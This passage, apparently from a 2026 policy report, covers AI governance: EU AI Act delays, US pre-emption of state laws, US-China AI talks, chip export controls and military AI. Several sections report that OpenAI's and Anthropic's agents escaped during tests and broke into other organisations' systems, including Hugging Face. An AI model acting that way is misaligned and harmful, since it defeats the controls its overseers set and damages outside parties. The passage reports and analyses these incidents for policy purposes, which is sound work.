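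The exercise did not commit either company to repeating it. Both called it a pilot, and OpenAI wrote that standardised tools would make future rounds easier. Commercial disputes can hinder further cooperation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access soon after the tests in a disagreement over its terms of use. A duty to provide access on a fixed schedule, or an independent body that ran the tests, would make cooperation less dependent on relations between the two companies.

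### Warnings between rivals

Companies also cooperate more permanently through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement as the first of its kind.

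The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as new jailbreaks; threats, such as the methods a particular group of attackers uses; and dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Companies have different reasons to share each of these. If Anthropic finds a jailbreak that also works on Google's model, it loses little by warning Google. It might even benefit, because a disaster involving Google's model could lead to stricter laws for everyone.

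Information about dangerous capabilities is more sensitive than information about jailbreaks. A company that warns its rivals that its new model can break into well-defended computer systems also tells them how advanced the model is. Since the agreement is voluntary, the company could share a jailbreak without disclosing the capability, and its competitors might not know.

The best-documented exchange served the companies' commercial interests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three American companies were using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. All three lose if a competitor copies their models this way, so rivalry with China gave them a reason to cooperate. According to the think tank FDD (2026), antitrust law still made them cautious about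 what they shared.

The Forum's membership limits what its warnings can achieve. When its executive director testified to Congress in June 2026, its members were still the same six American companies. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member, though their models could have the same weaknesses and dangerous capabilities.

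## Laws delayed or opposed in the name of competitiveness

A law can bind companies that stay out of voluntary arrangements such as the Frontier Model Forum, so following it doesn't put a company at a disadvantage to domestic rivals. But the government that passes the law may fear losing companies and investment to countries without one. In 2026 the European Union postponed part of its AI Act, citing competitiveness as one reason. In the United States, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried since 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

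### How governments compete over rules

Regulatory competition occurs when governments change their rules to attract or keep businesses. Suppose country A requires six months of safety testing for every AI system developed there, while country B requires none. B's developers release their systems sooner and win customers in both countries. Some of A's developers respond by building their next research centre in B. A loses jobs and tax revenue, so its government cuts the tests to three months. B's government had been considering tests of its own, but drops the idea after seeing A's losses. A credible threat to leave can have the same effect before any company has moved.

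A can avoid much of this by applying the rule to every system sold in the country, wherever its developer is based. A developer then gains no advantage in A's market by moving to B, and B's developers must run the same tests to sell in A. But A's hospitals and factories may still get new systems later than B's, and some foreign developers may decide that selling in A isn't worth the trouble.

If A is a big enough market, its rules may even spread abroad. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012, after the influence of EU rules on companies elsewhere. It depends on companies preferring to make one product for all markets. Suppose a company earns $300 million a year outside a strict market. Meeting the strict rules costs $20 million, and keeping a separate version for that market costs another $15 million. Selling the strict version everywhere avoids the $15 million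 but loses $5 million elsewhere, because some customers prefer the laxer product. The table shows the company's total profit in millions of dollars, with two variations:

| What the company does | Strict market worth $100m | Strict market worth $15m | Worth $100m, but strict version loses $40m elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the strict market | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Sells a separate version there | 365 | 280 | 365 |
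| Sells the strict version everywhere | 375 | 290 | 340 |

A jurisdiction's strict rules spread to other places only when its market is large and products that follow those rules sell almost as well elsewhere. Otherwise, companies leave that market or make a separate version for it.

Safety rules for frontier models should spread across borders more easily than many other product rules. When a developer tests a model to satisfy European regulators, the testing applies to that model wherever it is released. Labels on AI-generated pictures, by contrast, can be switched on or off for each country. Rules that delay release are an exception, because the developer can launch elsewhere first.

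Companies have responded to EU rules in different ways. In 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat developers that followed the EU's code of practice for AI models as complying with the state's own rules. But in 2024 Meta withheld a new family of models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. That dispute was mainly about data protection, but it shows that companies may withhold products even from a market of about 450 million people.

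Governments declare similar aims despite their rivalry, though declaring them requires little of them. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) reports shared priorities, such as accountability and data protection, in 1,041 policy documents from international bodies as different as NATO and the African Union.

### What the European Union postponed

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately from high-risk systems. A system is high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants, assessing borrowers or performing a safety function in a medical device. The company that provides such a system must manage its risks, keep detailed records and allow for human oversight.

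The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It changed some dates and left others alone:

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| European Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
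| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the omnibus for a broad pause on AI regulation. The EU's new ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

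### Late standards, competitiveness and lobbying

The European Commission's original proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), presents the changes as part of a programme to strengthen Europe's competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens. But the specific problem it describes is administrative. National governments were late in appointing the authorities and assessment bodies that would apply the high-risk rules, and the technical standards weren't ready. The European Union's final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives these delays as the reason for the new dates. It cites competitiveness for a separate measure, the development of standards for products that fall under two sets of rules.

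Standards matter because the Act's duties are general. For example, the Act requires hiring software to be suitably accurate but sets no error rate. If a company follows an official standard, regulators presume it has complied. Without one, the company has to guess how much testing is enough, and may have to redo it once a standard appears.

Late standards alone could explain a postponement, and Europe would have had that problem even without foreign competitors. Competitiveness better explains the wider package. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, links the package to a report by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. Draghi warned that excessive regulation "can hinder the competitiveness of EU companies compared to other blocs".

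Some of the proposed changes were unrelated to standards, such as ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI. That change accounted for more than half of the Commission's estimated savings of up to €429.5 million a year. Parliament and the national governments later restored a weaker version of the duty. Even the full saving is about 0.002% of the EU's annual output of roughly €18 trillion, so less paperwork by itself would do little for competitiveness. The Commission also feared that the old timetable would slow innovation, an effect this estimate doesn't cover.

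Lobbying may have affected the details of the delay. Under the Commission's original plan, the duties for hiring software and similar systems would have begun six months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for a fixed start on 2 December 2027, and the final law sets that date. If the standards were ready on 1 January 2027, the original plan would have started the duties in July, five months earlier than the final law does, and late standards alone wouldn't justify those extra months.

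However, national governments and Parliament's committees also wanted fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, and two telecoms groups failed to get the longer delay they requested. The treatment of machinery is a clearer sign of industry influence. In March 2026, several business organisations asked lawmakers to regulate AI in products through the safety laws for each type of product. Lawmakers then moved machinery out of most of the AI Act, a change the Commission hadn't proposed. The Commission must still write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules.

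The Commission carried out no formal impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and that there were no real alternatives to compare. But it could have compared a delay with interim guidance and lenient enforcement, and small businesses had asked for more guidance and support instead of legal changes. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether late standards made the delay necessary or just easier to justify.

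### The EU's rules for frontier models

The Omnibus made almost no changes to the EU's main rules for frontier models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce severe risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice that helps developers comply lists loss of control as one of the severe risks. These duties concern alignment much more directly than the rules for hiring software.

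Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents and commission independent evaluations with access to a model's source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can also restrict a model's access to the market or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or up to $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in revenue. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are.

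The Omnibus even strengthened central supervision. If a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, will usually supervise that system. This would cover an agent that OpenAI built on one of its own models. Central supervision makes it harder for EU countries to attract developers by enforcing the rules leniently.

The AI Office began using its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. It planned to open formal proceedings against both, though perhaps not until January 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal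 EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

A law that takes effect on time can still do little if it is weakly enforced. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, 38 of whom worked on AI safety. National rivalry could also discourage enforcement. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. If the Commission dropped a strong case against OpenAI or Anthropic because of such threats, that would be much better evidence that rivalry weakens rules on frontier models than the Omnibus is.

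The postponed rules still matter for cooperative multi-agent alignment because it includes the people whom AI systems affect. An employer's agent that negotiates with job applicants' agents may serve the employer faithfully while rejecting older applicants for no good reason. The high-risk duties should make such behaviour easier to find and correct, but they will now apply 16 months later.

### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

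In the United States, federal law can override state law on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. In 2025, House Republicans tried to pre-empt state AI laws by adding a ten-year moratorium on them to a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1 (*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

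Members of both parties warned about China at the time. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* describes a House hearing where Zach Nunn, a Republican, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation". Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, said China was making "an all-out push" to dominate artificial general intelligence. Another Republican, Dusty Johnson, said safety and speed were "conflicting values" and asked whether the United States could lose the race by pursuing safety.

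Two witnesses replied that a lack of regulation could also slow the country down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said the United States had too little nuclear energy largely because regulators had overreacted. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said an accident with no laws in place would lead to extreme overregulation. If they are right, modest rules now could speed up American developers in the long run.

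In November 2025 Trump wrote on social media that China would easily catch up unless one federal standard replaced the states' separate rules. On 11 December he signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order describes a race with adversaries and says American companies need freedom from burdensome regulation to win it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

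Competition with China doesn't explain all of this. Even a strict federal standard would spare companies from following 50 different sets of rules, but the White House also wanted the standard to be light. The executive order also objected that Colorado's law against discrimination by AI could force models to give false answers, an objection unrelated to China. And in the same month as the order, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

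A government worried mainly about China's progress would have more reason to restrict chip sales to China than to fight a state's disclosure rules, although supporters of the sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. The administration may sincerely fear China, but its general dislike of regulation explains more of its conduct.

The industry's main argument for federal pre-emption is that companies struggle to comply with many different state laws, which would be true even without competition from China. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The trade group CCIA estimates that pre-emption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, gives an example of conflicting laws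 in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Some laws make websites check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they could use to do it. A small company could struggle to follow both, but this is little evidence of whether publishing safety plans would be too great a burden for a frontier developer.

The campaign's clearest result so far is the weakening of an ordinary product rule, Colorado's law on AI used in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and before any court ruled, the state replaced it with one based mainly on giving people notice. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024.

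### The state laws that passed

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom gave competitiveness as one of several reasons for vetoing it. He argued that it could hold back innovation, and that it regulated models by their size instead of by how risky their uses were.

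In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires less than SB 1047 would have. The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, while OpenAI preferred a federal approach.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, while asking for a federal law. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund a political group that campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. A company's public support for a law may therefore not reliably show what its leaders want.

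Illinois followed California and New York in the summer of 2026. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, describes the Illinois law as an AI accountability measure that builds on the other two and seeks to advance a national standard led by the states. Knapp, who works for a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, argues that these states are creating a common standard instead of the patchwork that the industry fears. The states' similar approaches support his argument, and a developer can publish one safety plan that satisfies several of them.

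No frontier developer is known to have left California or withheld a model from it because of SB 53. In December 2026, Schruers still described withdrawal as a possibility for some services if state rules became too difficult. The lack of known departures counts against the warnings about an exodus, but only for laws that demand this little of developers. SB 53 doesn't make a developer delay a release or reach a minimum level of safety, so a company gives up little by staying. Developers might have reacted differently to SB 1047.

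### A ceiling or a floor

Of the federal attempts to override state AI laws, those in Congress would have affected frontier models most. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover these same areas. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who has drafted a similar law for his state, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

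The politics have since shifted in the states' favour. On 22 November the bipartisan National Governors Association called on Congress to preserve state authority over consumers, workers and children while the federal government handles national risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Three days earlier, Trahan had proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, leaving stricter ones in force.

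If the federal law were a ceiling and gave developers ten days to report a serious incident, it would replace New York's 72-hour limit. A federal floor would let New York keep its limit, and a developer that had to report there within 72 hours would have little reason to make other states wait a week longer. New York's stricter rule could then spread much as the EU's could. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

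## The talks between the United States and China

Fear of losing to China is one of the main reasons American politicians give for keeping AI regulation light. Even so, the two governments have begun to agree on a few rules covering nuclear weapons, AI accidents and military decisions. None of these agreements requires either country to slow its AI development.

### What the two governments announced

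On 16 November 2024, in Lima, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, and it gave neither country a way to check whether the other was complying.

The next agreement came in September 2026, when President Trump hosted Xi in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November. The White House also announced a channel for the two governments to tell each other about serious incidents.

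Beijing's version has almost the same content under a different name. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. According to the White House, both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but Chinese officials kept calling it AI.

The name could matter in a dispute. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while most researchers use it for systems far more capable than people, which Beijing claims not to be seeking. China could therefore argue that an agreement under the American name didn't cover its systems, which would be harder to argue under the Chinese name.

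The dialogue is also part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng lead it, and China's commerce ministry counts their September trade talks as the dialogue's first session, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This brings AI safety to the attention of senior officials, but a dispute over tariffs or minerals could interrupt the dialogue. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

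### The incident channel

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and broke into Hugging Face. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company in the same way, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick warning from Washington could prevent that, if Beijing believed it. But the warning would also reveal that an American model can get into a power company's computers, so Washington might hesitate to send it.

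In mid-November the channel was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Senior officials were still contacting each other directly. In September the two sides had not agreed on who would decide whether an incident was serious enough to report, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a column on a Chinese business site.

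The column suggests that a near miss led to the channel. It recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft had already taken off to support a boarding when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN published the story on 18 September, and Bessent and He met two days later. Neither government has linked the two events, and the dates alone are weak evidence of a connection, because officials usually prepare a summit well in advance.

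### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a more general account from China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That account is compatible with Bessent's but doesn't confirm the agreement he described.

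The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, in which Bessent said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a commander orders a drone raid and AI picks every target, the raid complies with the narrower version, because a human launched it, but breaks the broader one. Neither version would have prevented the boarding of the cargo ship, since people were involved throughout and most of them believed the chatbot.

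*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump said that the leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted moderate safety regulations. He didn't say what the guardrails were.

It is unclear whether the officials' dialogue held its planned November session. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN, reported that the next session was scheduled for the 27th. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, also reported that the session was planned for that month. No result of such a session is publicly known.

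### How far ahead the United States is

A joint slowdown could make both countries safer, but a government that expects the leader in AI to dominate the world may still refuse a slowdown that lets its rival catch up.

The size of the American lead depends on the measure. The Huxiu column cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which compares each country's best model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an Elo rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 had 1,464. A 39-point gap means the American model would win about 56% of votes.

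The column's figure of 2.7% for this gap has no useful meaning, because an Elo scale can start anywhere. If the site added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 1.6% and the American model would still win 56% of votes. The site measures which answers people like, so a country could be nearly level on that measure and far behind in hacking or in using AI to do AI research.

Chinese models have gained more ground in use. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, American models handled 76% of traffic in September 2025. A year later, Chinese models handled about three times as much traffic as American ones. Price may explain much of this change, and large companies often buy directly from the companies that make the models, so the figures are a poor guide to capability.

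Bessent thinks China's chips are "probably many years behind". Amodei estimates that American developers rarely lead by more than six to 12 months. His estimate is the most useful for judging a slowdown because it measures the lead in time, but it is one executive's estimate, and his company wants tighter rules.

The table shows how much of such a lead would remain if only the United States stopped advancing. The shortest delay is the six weeks by which Anthropic postponed its training run. The 126-day delay is Gould and Bostock's estimate of the effect of a 60-day waiting period. In the "half pace" columns, Chinese progress slows by half during the delay because it depends partly on copying American models.

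| American delay | Six-month lead, China at full pace | Six-month lead, China at half pace | 12-month lead, China at full pace | 12-month lead, China at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 4.6 months | 5.3 months | 10.6 months | 11.3 months |
| 126 days | 1.9 months | 3.9 months | 7.9 months | 9.9 months |
| One year | China leads by 6 months | Level | Level | 6 months |

The argument that slowing down would give China the lead is therefore strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but weak against a delay of a few weeks. Bessent adds that American labs must stay at the frontier to defend the country against attacks that use Chinese models. This is a reason to keep some lead, but it doesn't show how large the lead must be.

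### Why American safety depends on China

An American slowdown would also do nothing about dangerous systems built in China. Suppose each country's most advanced AI has an independent 10% chance of causing a global disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 19%. If the United States reduces its own risk to 1%, that chance falls to about 11%. If China does the same, it falls to about 2%.

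This is the case for an agreement with China, and it is why Amodei's plan for pacing ends with agreements between rival governments. But in the example, the United States removes more than two fifths of the total danger by acting alone. That would be a large benefit, provided its restraint didn't make China less careful. This counts against sceptics who argue from the same facts that American restraint is pointless unless China joins in.

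### Chips

The United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. The best chip that Chinese companies can now buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says they have ordered few. On 16 November, just before Trump left for Asia, his administration also restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent chips in foreign data centres. Under the new rule, data centres that serve customers in China must identify who will use the chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Sellers also need extra licences to send chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion.

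The new rule has reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on its own chips.

American officials say export controls are not open to negotiation. China's foreign ministry describes them as part of a "technological iron curtain". Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced that it and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The ministry objected to this as well.

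The controls make a slowdown easier for Washington to accept, because they help preserve its lead, but harder for Beijing, because China would have to slow down its AI work while still short of chips. China might agree in return for more chips, but it could then catch up faster, which Washington fears.

The controls may also make a future agreement harder to verify. When a Chinese company rents American chips in Malaysia, the operator knows how many the company uses and for how long. If the company trains on Chinese chips at home, outsiders don't have that information.

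Yet the dispute hasn't stopped the talks. *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg story published by Mint, reports that Bessent's own department helped write the new rule. Three days after the rule came out, Trump and Xi met and, according to Bessent, agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". If he is right, the two governments can agree on AI while they compete over chips, at least where the agreement doesn't affect which of them is ahead.

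### Accusations of copying

American companies also accuse Chinese developers of using distillation to copy their models. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, and spreading the work this way would probably make it harder to notice.

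On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, but China still took part in the dialogue that month. The US Treasury has also imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over the alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry says the allegations have no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026).

If the accusations are true, they support two opposite conclusions about a slowdown. A follower that copies the leader's models can use a pause to catch up with those already released. But it can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet, so slowing the leader would also slow the follower.

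The law professors Arbel and Tokson emphasise the second effect. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. But the release proved that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek produced a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. But they also say that the new approach gave Chinese labs more room to innovate for themselves, so a long American pause would slow China less and less as its developers made their own advances.

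### Checking an agreement

A government that agreed to slow down would want proof that its rival had done the same. Some limits are fairly easy to check without examining the software. Suppose the two countries ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, would need about 12 days to reach that number. If inspectors can confirm that the chips ran for only ten days, they know the company stayed below the limit.

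In practice the chips would run all year, because the company also uses the same data centre to answer customers' questions. The inspectors would have to distinguish that work from training, and the records that would let them do so could expose the company's methods. They would also need to know about every large data centre in the country, which smuggling makes harder. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled.

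Neither country is likely to give the other's safety inspectors access to its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Inspectors could instead send questions to a model and study its answers. Ten thousand test questions would be less than 0.1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's complaint, so the tests would give away little through distillation. But a good test of hacking ability would show the inspectors' government what the model can do, and no test would cover a model that its developer kept secret.

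So far these difficulties are mostly hypothetical. The two governments aren't known to have discussed any limit on training, so the difficulty of verifying one can't yet explain why they haven't agreed to it.

### Which dangers come first

Beijing says it wants specialised AI that makes industry more productive and improves people's lives, rather than an all-powerful general system. According to the Los Angeles Times, it sees the threat to the world as coming from American companies that build general AI with little government control. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems this year, which contradicts Bessent's claim that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models.

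Each government therefore thinks the other country's developers are the ones who need restraining. The two governments can more easily agree to address misuse by criminals or terrorists, because it threatens both of them and neither has to admit a fault. Reuters' sources expected the November talks to cover such misuse.

China rejected the slowdown that American executives proposed in September. Its officials say that they want to keep talking to Washington but that the United Nations should be the main channel for global rules (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". A country that is behind in AI has a reason to reject a slowdown even if it fears the technology, so China's refusal is not evidence that it considers AI safe.

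China's existing and proposed rules for its own AI developers count against the idea that it would let them do anything to win. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI that could sway public opinion. The assessment rules are largely about political control of what AI produces, so they are little guide to how China would handle an AI that escaped its developer's control. Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained on sensitive data and capable of hacking. These controls could reduce the attacks that worry Bessent, though Beijing may also want to keep valuable technology at home.

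### Whether there is a race to lose

Arbel and Tokson argue that American politicians are wrong to think of AI as a race, because it has no finish line like the Moon landing. The leader's advantage would keep shrinking as knowledge spread, unless the leader used it to disable its rival permanently. They also don't expect the leader to keep its customers, since people can easily switch to another model. The rapid change in OpenRouter's traffic fits that prediction.

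Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they face the objection that self-improving AI could make a small lead decisive. They reply that improvement usually gets harder over time and that shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader down. They published this reply in May, and METR's later estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up makes it less reassuring. Nobody knows how long such a speedup will last, or whether a rival could match it a few months later.

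They also warn that talk of a race can create one, because each country would see the other's investment as proof that it had been right to speed up. Such talk is especially prominent in Washington, where the White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". This is consistent with Rendall and colleagues' judgement that China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence.

But China can compete hard without aiming for superintelligence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, but argue that it isn't worth every risk. The table of delays supports their argument, since a country with a six-month lead can spend six weeks on safety and still be ahead.

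### Agreements within reach

The possible agreements differ in how much advantage each country would give up and how easily the other could check its compliance. The table lists them roughly in order, starting with those that would require the countries to give up the least.

| Agreement | Advantage given up | Ease of checking | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Almost none | High, because each side knows whether the other came | Began in September |
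| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Almost none, because neither leader wants to hand it over | Very low | Affirmed in 2024 |
| Warnings about serious incidents | Little, apart from what a warning reveals | Low, because a country may never learn of an incident its rival hid | Agreed, but not working in mid-November |
| Sharing ways to test models | Little | Medium, because each side can try the methods but can't see what the other held back | Planned |
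| Human involvement in major military operations | Some speed in combat | Very low | Agreed by Bessent's account, with no written text |
| Testing each other's models before release | Moderate, because tests reveal capabilities and may cause delays | Medium, because a developer can hide a model | No known agreement |
| A limit on the size of training runs | Large | Medium with inspections, low without them | No known agreement |
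| A halt to work on superintelligence | Very large | Low, because small teams could continue in secret | No known agreement |

Everything the two governments have agreed to is in the upper part of the table. The difficulty of verifying a pledge has mattered less than how much they would have to give up, since the nuclear and military pledges are among the hardest to verify. A country has little reason to cheat on a promise when keeping it means giving up almost nothing. Verification would matter far more for a limit on training, because whoever cheated could take the lead.

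We would expect this pattern if rivalry were preventing agreements that require large sacrifices, but it doesn't prove that rivalry is the cause. Trump also dislikes regulation for other reasons, and governments often make easy promises before harder ones. The talks on AI are only a few months old.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. They could put the Shenzhen pledge in writing or open the incident channel without changing who is ahead. An agreement to test each other's models before release would be a better sign that they can cooperate when doing so means giving something up.

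## Limits on military AI

On 9 January 2026, ten months before Trump and Xi discussed keeping humans involved in military decisions, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered the American armed forces to adopt AI faster. In his memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Later that year, the Pentagon broke with a supplier that insisted on two limits, and the United States declined to endorse international principles on military AI and opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

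### The case for speed

Hegseth wants the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. One project will build AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and attacking it.

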